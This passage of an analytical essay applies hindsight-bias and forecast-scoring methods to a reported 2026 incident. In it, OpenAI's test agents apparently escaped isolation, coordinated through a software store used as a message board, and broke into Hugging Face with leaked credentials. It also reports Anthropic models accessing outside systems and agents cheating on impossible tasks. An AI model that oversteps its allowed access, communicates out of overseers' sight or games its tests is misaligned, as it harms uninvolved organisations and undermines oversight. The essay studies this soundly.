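People can also become better informed about a subject while remembering their earlier views of it less accurately. Groß and colleagues (2023), whose work is the starting point for *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating*, asked people to estimate the values of some objects and then taught them the true values. The participants' estimates for new objects improved, but their memories of their original estimates shifted towards the true values.

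Roese and Vohs argue that it is proper to use knowledge of an outcome to decide what to do next, but a mistake to use it to judge what somebody should have known earlier. After July 2026, any company that finds its agents exchanging messages through a software store should treat this as an emergency. Whether OpenAI's staff should have done so in May depends on what they knew at the time.

### Outcome bias

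Someone can judge the probabilities correctly and still judge the decision-maker unfairly because they know the outcome. Baron and Hershey (1988) demonstrated this in five experiments on medical and financial decisions. In one case, a surgeon offered a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and lengthen his life, but killed 8% of patients. Some participants read that the operation succeeded and others that the patient died. They rated the decision more favourably when the patient lived, although both versions plainly stated the same risk. Outcomes also affected how competent participants thought the decision-maker was. Most of the participants Baron and Hershey asked said that outcomes should not count, but outcomes influenced their ratings anyway.

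Russo and Schoemaker found something similar with managers, who judged a case in which a company could launch a product with a 50% chance of success or one with a 60% chance. Either product would earn a million dollars if it succeeded. The company chose the one with the 60% chance, which failed, and a competitor later succeeded with the other. The choice was plainly correct on the information given, but the managers rated it 4.4 on average, on a scale from 1 (clearly wrong) to 7 (clearly right).

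Knowing the outcome also changes how professional reviewers judge a case. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 experienced anaesthetists to assess the anaesthetic care in 21 cases in which a patient had been harmed. They wrote a second version of each case that was identical except that a temporary injury became permanent, or the reverse. The share of reviewers who called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points when the injury changed from temporary to permanent, and rose by 28 points when it changed from permanent to temporary.

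An outcome can still be useful evidence about a decision when little else is known. Careless decisions lead to harm more often than careful ones, so someone who knows only that a company's agents broke into another company has some reason to suspect carelessness. But once an analyst knows what the staff saw, what options they had and what rules they were working under, the outcome adds little. The participants in the experiments above already had that information.

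Outcome bias also lets careless people escape blame when they are lucky. If OpenAI's agents had found no working Hugging Face credentials in July, few people would have criticised the company for leaving the message board running in June, even though the decision would have been no better or worse.

### What reduces the bias

Warning people about hindsight bias does very little to reduce it. Fischhoff's instruction to ignore the ending hardly changed participants' answers. When Kamin and Rachlinski explicitly told a further group to beware of hindsight, 56% found the city negligent, compared with 57% of those who received no warning. Opening a retrospective with a promise to avoid hindsight therefore does little to prevent the bias.

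A better method is to explain how things could have turned out differently. Roese and Vohs describe an experiment in which clinicians learnt the correct diagnosis of a case and then had to give a reason why each rival diagnosis might have been correct. This reduced their hindsight bias but did not remove it. The method seems to work because it makes people recall facts that do not fit the outcome.

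Listing alternative outcomes can also backfire. People who try to list ten find it hard, and they may take the difficulty as a sign that nothing else could have happened, so Roese and Vohs recommend stopping at two or three. An alternative can strengthen hindsight bias if it neatly explains the real outcome, as in "If only OpenAI had sealed the software store properly, none of this would have happened." It is safer to include at least one alternative that depends on chance, such as the agents failing to find any leaked credentials.

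The surest method is to hide the outcome from the person making the judgement. Gordon describes an exercise in which trainee Israeli intelligence officers receive disguised versions of the reports available before the surprise attack that began the 1973 Yom Kippur War. Although the trainees have studied that intelligence failure at length, they fail to predict the attack year after year. Gordon heard this anecdote from former members of the intelligence corps and gives no figures, but it shows how such a test would work.

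The outcome of a famous incident is often impossible to hide. By August, nearly every security expert had heard of the Hugging Face break-in, and the same problem applies to a language model that has read about it. A company could still test individual decisions. It could take an alert from June, remove the identifying details, mix it with alerts from runs that ended harmlessly, and ask outside engineers which ones they would have passed to their superiors. If most picked the June alert, that would give some support to the claim that it stood out.

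Writing down a prediction in advance does not by itself prevent the bias, and the record helps only if somebody goes back and reads it. Fischhoff and Beyth found that students who had recorded forecasts later misremembered them about as badly as students who had made none misjudged what they would have forecast. Rubin discusses a survey by Blank and colleagues of 351 researchers presenting conference posters. Those who had registered their plans in advance did not differ from the others in how expected their results seemed afterwards.

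Gordon also lists remedies that institutions can use without changing how anyone thinks. They can raise the standard of proof needed to assign blame, examine several incidents together, or judge people against rules that were set before the event. The last is the easiest to apply to an AI company, because its test plans and safety policies set out what its agents were and were not supposed to do.

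### Reconstructing what each person knew

Accident investigators have developed a working method for the same problem. *The Hindsight Bias*, a chapter of Sidney Dekker's guide for investigators, opens with the questions people ask after a failure, such as how the staff could not have noticed. Dekker, who studies human error, argues that investigators have to understand these reactions before they can understand the failure itself. He thinks an investigation should find out why people's actions made sense to them at the time. In a passage quoted in a commentary on Fischhoff's paper, David Woods, Richard Cook and colleagues similarly warned that knowing the outcome "trivializes the situation" that people faced and makes the right choice look clear.

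To follow this advice, an investigator takes one decision at a time and lists the information the person had received by then, including what later proved irrelevant. The investigator also records what else the person was dealing with, what they thought was happening, and the drawbacks of each option, then works forwards to the next decision. Working backwards from the accident is quicker but produces a single chain of events in which every step seems to lead to the outcome. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, extends the method to organisations. Investigators using her approach ask what each manager, department and regulator was responsible for, and what each believed about the state of the system.

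Investigators must also decide how far back to trace an incident's causes. The safety researcher Jens Rasmussen observed that they tend to stop at a familiar cause that somebody knows how to fix. An inquiry into an AI incident could therefore easily stop at unpatched software, even if another cause was more important.

Explaining why somebody acted does not clear them of blame. If a doctor did not know about a patient's allergy because she never opened the notes, that explains her mistake, but she was still negligent. The reconstruction should therefore cover what people had a duty to find out as well as what they knew. It should also cover the duties of those who decided how many staff would be on call and which alerts would reach senior managers. Including these duties helps answer critics who may say that almost any decision can be made to look sensible from the inside, and that a company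 that trained dangerous agents would be glad to have its failures described as understandable.

The method can also make a verdict harsher. An analyst who ignores the outcome has to criticise reckless decisions that did no harm, most of which now go unnoticed. The analyst also has to check the records before accepting the excuse that nobody could have foreseen an event. If the records show that somebody warned of it in writing, the excuse is much harder to defend.

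### "The warning signs were obvious"

Several commentators have made a similar claim about OpenAI's training and test runs from May 2026 onwards. OpenAI's technical report gives enough detail to test the claim, although outsiders have not checked the report. The table shows what three groups within the company knew.

| Date | Who | What they knew | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team | An agent was using a message board, and there had been forbidden internet access | Agents went on using the board |
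| 27 June | Staff answering a security alert | Agents taking ExploitGym were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into the network | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 and 6 July | Leaders responsible for handling incidents | Artifactory had become unstable and had weaknesses that agents could exploit; the message board and its importance were not apparent to them | OpenAI blocked the known weaknesses, rebuilt the store and resumed testing |

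If "obvious" means that people at OpenAI said at the time that a serious breach was coming, there is no public evidence for it. Staff saw the activity, but OpenAI has not published the messages they wrote about it, which would show whether anyone was alarmed. Interviews after July would be much weaker evidence, because knowing the outcome would change how people on both sides of any argument about stopping the runs remember it.

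If the claim instead means that the break-in was bound to happen, it is too strong. The attack on Hugging Face also required working credentials, which an agent found on the internet on 10 July, and exploitable security flaws at Hugging Face. Without these, the agents might have attacked somebody else or failed. It is easier to argue that some kind of serious breach was likely, because by the end of June agents had reached the internet and obtained administrator access to Artifactory. An analyst who calls the outcome inevitable should say whether that means this particular break-in or some kind of serious breach.

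Knowing the outcome can change how relevant an earlier event seems. On 13 May, an agent that needed a missing file searched for it on Hugging Face, using somebody's publicly exposed access token. Today this looks like a precursor to the July incident. In May it would have been one odd event among a great many, and OpenAI had intentionally allowed internet access in that run. The agent's use of another person's token was still a reason for concern, but nothing about it suggested that Hugging Face would later be a victim.

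Whether an incident was foreseeable depends on who was meant to foresee it. According to OpenAI, the leaders who approved the return to testing in July did not know about the message board, so the signs cannot have been obvious to them. The responders on 27 June, however, had correctly worked out what the agents were doing. OpenAI had designed the test so that each agent would work alone, without open internet access, and the responders did not need to predict an attack on another company to see that the agents were outside those limits.

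The responders' advice not to stop the run can be judged without mentioning Hugging Face. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to attack software, so a scan of the network may have looked like part of the exercise. But the isolation of the agents was the main safeguard in a test with other safeguards switched off, and the responders knew it had failed. Pausing the run would have meant losing some time and computing. On that information the advice looks like a mistake, and it would still look like one if the agents had never left OpenAI's systems. The leaders also did not know what the responders had found, and the people who designed the reporting system may be more to blame for that failure of communication than the staff on call.

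OpenAI wrote in the summary of its findings that, with the benefit of hindsight, some early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, but in the full technical report it wrote "could have". The second wording describes a missed opportunity rather than a mistake. OpenAI didn't need to mention hindsight in either document if the signals already called for action on the day they arrived, as the alert of 27 June seems to have done.

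A fairer version of the commentators' sentence would be "By 27 June, staff at OpenAI knew that agents in a test had escaped their isolation, and the leaders responsible for incidents did not learn how serious this was before testing resumed." This is less dramatic, but readers can check each part against a dated record. It also leaves open how clearly the alert stood out to those who received it. Establishing that would require knowing how many similar alerts the same staff had handled that month, a number OpenAI has not published.

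## Recovering earlier predictions and fixing what counts as a hit

People misremember even their own forecasts, so an analyst who wants to know who predicted an incident has to work from texts written before it. The analyst must decide which texts to read, what each one predicted, and how closely an event has to match a prediction to count as a hit. Anyone who makes these decisions while looking at the outcome can make almost any writer seem right. Making the decisions in a fixed order, and writing each one down before starting on the next, makes this much harder to do.

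### Collecting the predictions

The analyst starts with a rule for choosing predictions that doesn't depend on whether they came true. For the Hugging Face incident, the rule might cover every question about AI and unauthorised access on two forecasting websites before July 2026, and everything that ten AI safety writers and ten sceptics published about AI agents in the previous three years. Searching for "people who predicted this" is quicker, but it leaves out the predictions that turned out wrong.

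Such a rule brings in forecasts that an article about who foresaw the break-in would probably leave out. *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023), a question on the forecasting website Metaculus, asked whether a disaster of that size would be widely attributed to an AI cyberattack before 2025. Forecasters gave it a 1% chance, and it did not happen. That was a good forecast about AI and hacking, and any confident prediction of such a disaster by then was a miss.

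Distant deadlines can also bias the collection. In 2026, a question about whether something will happen before 2033 can already be settled as Yes, but it can't be settled as No until 2033. An analyst who gathers only settled questions will therefore include the early hits of long-range forecasters and none of their misses. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) discusses a similar problem in tests of AI models and recommends using only questions for which every possible answer could be confirmed by the time of scoring.

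The analyst then records each prediction in its original words, with its date. Forecasts on websites can change, so the analyst also needs the date of the copy. In May 2025 Metaculus, which combines its users' estimates into a community forecast, opened the question *When will an AI gain unauthorized access to systems* (2025), which asks about systems outside the AI's designated environment. On 4 July 2025, the median date was 10 July 2028, meaning that the forecasters as a group thought the event equally likely to come before or after that day. By 24 November the median had moved to 20 November 2028. A sensible rule is to use the last available copy from before the event, though the forecast may have changed between that copy and the event.

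### Restating a prediction so that it can fail

Most predictions in essays and interviews are too vague to score as written. The analyst restates each one as a claim about a kind of system, a kind of act, the conditions and a deadline, and leaves blank any part the author didn't specify. The table does this for the Metaculus question and for two published remarks. One is from the *AI 2027* scenario, as quoted in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). The other is from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*.

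| Prediction | System | Act | Conditions | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*: training in coding and browsing will "also make it a good hacker" | The leading company's newest agent | Hacks skilfully | Blank | Late 2025 |
| Marcus, July 2026: expect "more incidents of this type" | Blank | Presumably, breaks into another organisation | Blank | Blank |
| Metaculus date question | An AI | Gains unauthorised access outside its environment | Blank | Forecasters give a probability for every date |

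The remark in *AI 2027* is about ability and doesn't predict that an agent will use that ability against people who never agreed to a test. Epoch AI argued in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), published the day after OpenAI's disclosure, that expert assessments and several benchmarks had already led it to expect models capable of such an attack, though the details would have been hard to predict. Someone could have expected this ability in June and still thought a break-in unlikely, so predictions about ability and behaviour need separate scores. Epoch AI also mentioned some earlier evidence about behaviour, a case from the UK's AI Security Institute in which a model accidentally given an impossible hacking task tried to get into the testing infrastructure.

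Marcus's remark leaves out so many details that almost any outcome would fit it. An analyst could add them, for example "at least five disclosed cases by the end of 2027", but that would be the analyst's prediction, not his. It is better to ask Marcus what he meant, if possible before the outcome is known. Failing that, the analyst can score the narrowest and broadest reasonable readings and publish both results.

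If no outcome would have counted against a prediction, the analyst should mark it as unscorable and report how many of each author's predictions were unscorable. Counting vague predictions as hits would reward vagueness, and counting them as misses would blame authors for errors they did not make. A vague warning such as "Agents may do harm in ways nobody has thought of" can still be a fair reason to take precautions, but it doesn't help anyone decide whose forecasts to trust.

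### Writing the scoring rule before looking

The scoring rule has to cover near misses, because they can change the result a good deal. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own forecasts made between 2018 and 2025. It counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its success rate is 48% if partial hits count for nothing, 57% if they count for half and 59% if they are left out altogether. All three methods are defensible, so readers need to know that the grader chose one before adding up the results. The next best option is to publish the results of more than one method, as the State of AI Report did with the first two figures.

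A good rule also settles how late an event may come, which event counts if there are several, and what any ambiguous words mean. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay, predicted that AI as capable as people across the board would arrive by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) graded the essay's major predictions and listed the evidence that would reverse each verdict. The list makes it harder for the grader to defend a verdict later by changing its meaning.

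People who don't know who wrote the predictions should do the scoring. After an incident, the people who made the predictions often score them themselves. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, matches the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents to the institute's own framework of warning signs that people are losing control of AI. The matches may be correct, but the title claims that the institute foresaw the incidents, which is itself a reason to want somebody else to check them.

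An organiser can remove names and telltale phrases, mix in predictions of events that never happened, and give the whole set to at least two scorers who work separately. The scorers will still know about the Hugging Face incident, so they will be open to hindsight bias, but they can't favour a friend or punish a rival. The organiser should also publish how often the scorers disagreed. If they disagreed on a third of the predictions, small differences between forecasters mean very little.

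### How forecasters did on the Hugging Face incident

On 24 November 2025, the Metaculus date question had 16 forecasters. Their median date for an AI gaining unauthorised access was 20 November 2028, and their lower quartile was 8 April 2027, so they gave a 25% chance of it happening by that April. OpenAI's agents first ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July 2026, about 28 months before the median date and nine months before the lower quartile.

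The group had therefore given less than a 25% chance to a case so early. Suppose it had spread the 25% evenly over the 500 days from the date of the copy to the lower quartile. The break-in came 229 days into that period, which gives:

25% × 229 / 500 = about 11%

This figure is rough, because nobody knows how the forecasters would have divided up those months. But they had little reason to be embarrassed, because even perfectly calibrated forecasters should expect a quarter of events to arrive before their lower quartile.

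Over a longer period, forecasters thought such an event very likely. In an April 2025 copy of *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access*, a question on Manifold, where people mostly bet play money on forecasts, the chance of this happening before 2033 was 88%. The Metaculus question it was based on stood at 95% on 2 November 2025, with 130 forecasters. So the event was widely expected, but it came earlier than expected. A journalist could write an honest article about either fact, and the two articles would leave readers with opposite impressions.

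A forecast for a very short period is even easier to misread. Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access* (2024) asked the same thing with a deadline of the end of 2024. Its 29 forecasters put the chance at 5%, and the answer was No. But the question was open only from 9 to 10 December 2024, so the 5% covered about three weeks. If the same chance applied to each of the 17 such periods in a year, the chance of at least one case would be 1 − 0.95¹⁷, or about 58%. The forecasters probably didn't think the yearly chance was that high, and some may have been allowing for an odd ruling on the answer. Still, it would be a mistake to quote the 5% as evidence that people in 2024 thought such an event very unlikely.

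### Did the incident meet the criteria?

Forecasting sites resolve questions using written rules called resolution criteria. The archived copies of the Metaculus date question and the "before 2033" market show titles and probabilities but not the full criteria, so any verdict on them is provisional. The date question's title fits the incident well, because the agents left the environment OpenAI had set for them and used stolen credentials to enter another company's systems.

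The July break-in may not have been the first such case, though, and the answer to a question about when something will happen depends on the first case, even if a later one is more famous. Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, these cases went back to April 2026. If one of them qualifies, the event happened about 31 months before the forecasters' median date.

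The "before 2033" question is harder to settle because of the word "independently". According to its background text, what had not yet happened was an AI acting "without human guidance". No human guided the break-in itself, as Engadget's *OpenAI admits its models hacked Hugging Face on their own* reported, but OpenAI had prompted the models to pursue advanced exploitation. Marcus thought the system was following instructions and had not set high-level goals of its own. Alan Woodward similarly said in Scientific American that the system "was asked to do something, and it did it."

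The answer is Yes if "independently" means that nobody directed the attack on Hugging Face, but probably No if it means that the agents had to choose their own ultimate goal. The first reading is closer to the background text, which contrasts such attacks with AI that helps human hackers. A scorer who chose between the readings in August, knowing which forecasters would benefit, would have trouble convincing anyone that the choice was neutral.

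Another market, Manifold's *Will an AI system autonomously access restricted high-risk systems or data*, shows how detailed good criteria are. Its title seems to describe the July incident, but its criteria are much stricter. The market has a deadline of the end of 2045 and stood at 61%, with very few traders.

| What the criteria require | Whether the July incident qualifies |
|---|---|
| A deployed system, used in the real world | Doubtful: the agents were taking an internal test, and about 95% ran on an unreleased model |
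| Access to a system restricted because its misuse could cause serious harm, such as a power grid or a private store of severe exploits | Doubtful: the agents opened datasets apparently linked to hacking tests, which may not be dangerous enough |
| No explicit instruction to break into that system | Yes |
| Official findings, and an official description of the event as a serious breach | Unclear: it may depend on whether California's lawsuit counts |

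On a strict reading, the answer is No, or at least not yet. Manifold's *Major company suffers serious damage from AI agent in 2026?*, which stood at 21% in April 2026, differs again because it covers damage to a large company from an agent that its own staff started. The harm to Hugging Face would not count, because OpenAI's staff started the agents, but the harm to OpenAI's own infrastructure might if it was serious enough. Someone who says that "the markets predicted it" should therefore name the market.

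### The Brier score

To compare forecasters who gave probabilities, an analyst needs a measure of how far each probability was from what happened. The usual choice is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950 for checking weather forecasts. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, use it in its simplest form:

Brier score = (P − Y)²

P is the forecast probability, and Y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible forecast scores 1, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. For a 5% forecast of an event that fails to happen and a 20% forecast of an event that happens, the scores are:

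(0.05 − 0)² = 0.0025

(0.20 − 1)² = 0.64

Squaring the difference gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe, because doing so gives them the lowest, and therefore best, expected score. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 20% chance. If she says 20%, her expected score is 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16. If she says 0% to sound decisive, it is 0.20, and if she says 50% to be safe, it is 0.25.

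The score still depends on the deadline. The next table applies the deadline to the forecasts above, assuming the July incident counts as the event in every row except the first.

| Forecast | Probability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 (Metaculus, December 2024) | 5%, did not happen | 0.0025 |
| By 11 July 2026 (worked out from Metaculus, November 2025) | About 11% | About 0.79 |
| By 8 April 2027 (same forecast) | 25% | 0.56 |
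| By 20 November 2028 (same forecast) | 50% | 0.25 |
| Before 2033 (Manifold, April 2025) | 88% | 0.014 |

Three of these scores come from one forecast by the same 16 people, and they range from mediocre to very bad. An analyst who picks the deadline after the event can choose among the scores. The simplest protection is to use only deadlines stated in the question, or to average the score over a series of dates fixed in advance.

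One event cannot show whether a forecaster is well calibrated, whatever deadline is chosen. A calibrated forecaster's 20% forecasts come true about 20% of the time, and the same holds for other probabilities. After a single event, the share of her 20% forecasts that came true can only be 0% or 100%. The forecaster who scored 0.64 may have judged the odds correctly, and this event may have been the one in five that happens. A forecaster who says 100% to every alarming question would score a perfect 0 on this event but would score badly on a list that included disasters that did not happen.

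Even a long record leaves some doubt about how good a forecaster is. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives a 20% chance to each of 50 unrelated events, about 10 should happen, but anything from 5 to 15 would be unremarkable. A record of that length can show that someone is badly overconfident, but it is too short to tell which of two fairly good forecasters is better.

Forecasters can build such records faster by answering many small questions, including questions about the incident itself. One Metaculus question, *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm" in the July* (2026), is whether the agents took any OpenAI model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In September 2026, 14 forecasters gave this a 7% chance. They will score about 0.86 if somebody confirms it in time and 0.005 if nobody does. Nobody will have to argue about what they meant.

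### AI models as graders

In August 2026, Luke Muehlhauser used Anthropic's Claude models to assess how prescient the early AI safety community had been. Muehlhauser used to run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. He gave the models four documents from before 2015 and asked how accurate or prescient each one seemed, and which of its claims were most clearly false or uncalibrated. He then asked the models to check their findings for problems. He did not steer the verdicts further, and he said he had not vetted them.

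According to Muehlhauser's summary of the verdicts, an essay that Yudkowsky drafted in 2006 and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* were both mostly right about the shape of the problem but mostly wrong about the shape of the technology. Stephen Omohundro's 2008 paper argued that advanced AI systems would develop certain basic drives, such as acquiring resources. In the models' assessment, some of these drives had now appeared, although today's AI is not built as Omohundro expected. The models rated Yudkowsky both the most wrong and the most prescient participant in the fourth document, a conversation from 2013.

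The exercise has strengths. The documents are old and public, so nobody can have adjusted them to fit the incident, and the models did report large errors. An AI model can also read a whole book and list its claims far faster than a person can, so it is useful for finding passages for people to check.

It is much weaker as a measure of foresight. Muehlhauser chose the documents himself and did not present them as a fair sample. He and Dario Amodei, who now runs the company that makes Claude, both took part in the 2013 conversation. The question covered both successes and failures, which encouraged a mixed verdict. The models also had information about how things stood in the summer of 2026, and they judged whole documents without first restating the predictions or fixing a scoring rule.

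A control group would make the results easier to interpret. Somebody could give the same models documents from the same years by people who thought AI risk was a distraction, and ask the same question. If the models also judged the sceptics mostly right about the shape of the problem, the original verdict would be better evidence of how Claude grades than of who was right. If the sceptics did much worse, even with their names removed, the verdict on the safety writers would deserve more weight. Documents about an unrelated technology would help show how leniently the models grade in general.

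An earlier assessment by Claude of Marcus's public statements, included in the LessWrong post *Joshua Achiam public statement analysis*, gives a small hint of such generosity. Claude found that many of Marcus's points had held up and called his emphasis on AI safety "prescient", the word Muehlhauser later used in his question. The person who posted the assessment suspected that Claude likes saying nice things about people and suggested controlling for this. One example doesn't establish a habit, but adding a control group would take little effort.

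### How knowledge of the outcome leaks into a model's answers

Researchers have studied a closely related problem, because they often test AI models as forecasters by asking them about past events. A model may have read about the outcome in training, so a good score can reflect memory rather than skill. Zhang and Stadie show how little memory this takes. Suppose a model would honestly have given 20% to an event that happened, scoring 0.64. If a trace of the outcome pulls its forecast halfway towards the truth, it says 60% and scores 0.16. Half of the leaked information has removed three-quarters of the error:

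Share of the error removed = w × (2 − w), where w is the fraction of the distance moved

With w at 0.3, the model already removes 51% of the error. On this account, the distortion is greatest when an outcome surprised forecasters and the training texts covered it heavily. Both are likely for a famous AI incident.

Telling a model to forget the outcome doesn't seem to work well. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026), researchers gave nine models 470 settled Metaculus questions and told them to use only what was known before a certain date. If the instruction had worked, the models should have done equally well on events from before and after their training data ended, but they did not. One likely reason is that models can't reliably tell what date their own knowledge comes from, as *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) argues.

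The before-and-after comparison can suggest contamination where there is none. Zhang and Stadie applied it to five leading models, using only questions settled after each model's training data ended, so that none could have memorised an answer. Four of the five still looked contaminated. Models know more about the months just before their training ended, and this knowledge goes out of date, so their scores fall over time even when no answers have leaked. Some of the gap in the nine-model experiment may have the same cause, although it would be rash to assume that all of it does.

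Zhang and Stadie recommend comparing a model with another whose training ended before the events in question. The audit in *HindsightBench* (2026) is meant to make testing cheaper. It costs $19 to $30 for a mid-priced commercial model and has been run on 15 models. The paper warns that the audit's main measure can change with the numerical precision at which a company runs the model, so a result for one version may not hold for another.

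Most of this research is about forecasting, but a grader, unlike a forecaster, is supposed to know the outcome. That knowledge can still bias the grader at an earlier step, when it decides what an old, ambiguous sentence meant. A model that has seen an account of agents sharing a message board may read collaboration between AI systems into a passage that a reader in 2008 would have understood quite differently. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) describes a test in which researchers ask a model for an estimate with and without the true value. A shift towards the truth indicates hindsight bias. To adapt this test for grading, researchers could ask a model what a passage predicts, with and without an account of the incident, and compare the answers.

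An analyst could also have a model whose training ended before July 2026 list the predictions in each document, restate them and draft the scoring rule. People, or a newer model whose work they check, would then compare the predictions with what happened.

### The grading of *AI 2027*

In early 2026, AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published its grading of the scenario's predictions for 2025. The graders had a stake in the result and knew whose predictions they were scoring, as Muehlhauser did. But the scenario had been public since April 2025 and many of its claims had numbers and dates, so anyone who distrusts the grades can redo them.

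AI Futures Project gave each numerical prediction a pace, where 1 means the world was keeping up with the scenario and 0.5 means it was moving half as fast. Overall, progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual figure was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was $18 billion in the scenario and about $20 billion in reality. A company reached a $500 billion valuation in October 2025 instead of June.

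The overall figure depends on the averaging method. Averaging by category gives 58% to 66%, while the 15 individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. AI Futures Project preferred to average by category because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power and would otherwise dominate the result. It could have made this choice after seeing the results, but it disclosed both sets of figures and emphasised the one that made its own scenario look worse.

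An error in the original publication also complicated scoring. One prediction concerned the length of coding tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time. Progress ran at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the group's model, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown on the erroneous graph the group had shared. Under a rule that scores the original published text, the forecast's score is 0.66, and the 1.04 figure is useful information about the model behind it.

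Changes in measurement can also affect a grade. A review on the blog Second Thoughts highlighted a figure of 17% in the grading of the prediction about how much AI would speed up AI research. One of the scenario's authors replied that the figure compares the actual pace of progress with the predicted pace, rather than measuring the speed-up itself, and that it was so low mainly because the group had since lowered its estimate of what the speed-up had been in early 2025. The grade therefore combines an error in predicting the future with an error in estimating the starting point.

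The verdict that most of the descriptive predictions were "on pace" is less informative. AI Futures Project admitted that one long passage, about how companies train models and write rules for them, was already true when the scenario came out. The scenario also predicted that developers would update models "frequently", and a reader complained that the word was undefined. But its prediction that the leading company would be 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals was a clear miss, since the graders put the real lead at 0 to 2 months. Its prediction that models in everyday use would cause no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024 was harder to grade. In 2025 a chatbot called itself MechaHitler, but users had partly prompted this, and a footnote had excluded user-prompted behaviour. The graders listed the incident as a potential counterexample.

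Other people's forecasts from the same period provide a control group, which Muehlhauser's exercise lacked. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecaster in a survey expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025. The actual score was 81%, so *AI 2027* was not alone in overestimating progress. The surveyed forecasters also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two, whereas *AI 2027* was close in its forecast of OpenAI's revenue.

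AI Futures Project wrote in early 2026 that AI seemed very strong at helping people hack, but that it was unclear how good AI was at hacking on its own. The July break-in removed most of that doubt. The scenario's remark about a good hacker therefore counts as a hit on ability, perhaps a few months late, though the same passage doesn't describe an agent leaving a test or attacking an uninvolved company. Alexander's claim after the incident was about the scenario's account of how training gives models goals, and a hit on hacking ability doesn't settle whether that account is correct.

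## How strongly one incident supports one explanation over another

Alexander thought the Hugging Face incident bore out *AI 2027*'s account of how training gives models goals. The incident supports that account only to the extent that it would have been less likely if the account were wrong. Similarly, when a doctor suspects tuberculosis, a cough is weak evidence because colds also cause coughs, while blood in the phlegm is much stronger evidence because colds rarely produce it.

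Bayes' rule, which also lay behind the smoke alarm calculation, makes this exact. For two rival explanations, A and B, and a piece of evidence, E:

P(A | E) / P(B | E) = P(A) / P(B) × P(E | A) / P(E | B)

P(E | A) is the probability of the evidence if A is true, so the right-hand side is the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

Support for A over B depends on how likely the evidence is under A compared with B, rather than on how likely it is under A alone. If the evidence had a 1% chance under A and a 0.01% chance under B, the ratio is 100, although believers in either would have expected something else. Surprise is therefore a poor guide to support. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander wrote that nothing about the incident was conceptually new, while Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence that it had surprised her. Both may have described their expectations correctly, but neither remark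 shows which explanation the evidence supports over its rivals.

The rule also requires that A and B cannot both be true, which much of the public argument about the incident overlooked.

### What each reading claims

According to Alexander, training a model on tasks gives it goals at several levels: to succeed at the current task, to repeat the kinds of actions that brought success before, and to gain abilities that make success more likely in general. As an example of the second, he cites GPT-5.1, which silently used a calculator to add 1 and 1 on about 5% of unrelated queries, apparently because training had somehow rewarded using the calculator. He accepts that the agents were in some sense doing what OpenAI told them to, but thinks that misalignment was always going to look like this.

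Newport points out that a language model only produces text, so OpenAI connected it to a harness, a control program that prompts the model for a plan and then carries out the steps. Models often produce odd plans, and the systems tested on ExploitGym are meant to get round restrictions and break into servers. Newport adds that the test's creators had already found agents frequently using a weakness other than the one in their instructions. He sees an attack on an outside company as the sort of thing that happens when a company lets a harness carry out unpredictable plans without restricting it properly.

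Others put more of the blame on the test. David Spies, whom Alexander quotes in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, argued that the test's designers knew their puzzles had unintended solutions but left them in and used an AI judge to reject those solutions afterwards. Alexander took this to mean that an agent had to guess which solution the designers wanted, but this looks wrong because Wijk and colleagues found that the instructions named the weakness to use. However, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way, so many agents could not have passed honestly.

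Those agents also had little to lose by cheating. According to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face* (2026), which relays a Fortune article, the computer scientist Brad Knox and two co-authors found that an agent received the same fail whether it admitted defeat or was caught cheating. Knox thought this was probably one reason for the agents' behaviour.

Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, thought the model did what OpenAI asked of it. OpenAI first treated the break-in mainly as a security problem, but by September it attributed the incident to models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks".

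One can also think that the agents were misaligned and that their behaviour is weak evidence about whether OpenAI's alignment training works. Such training is meant to make a model behave as its developers intend. Shlegeris, of Redwood Research, suspected that OpenAI had not given some of the models involved any alignment training, and warned people worried about AI risk against claiming too much.

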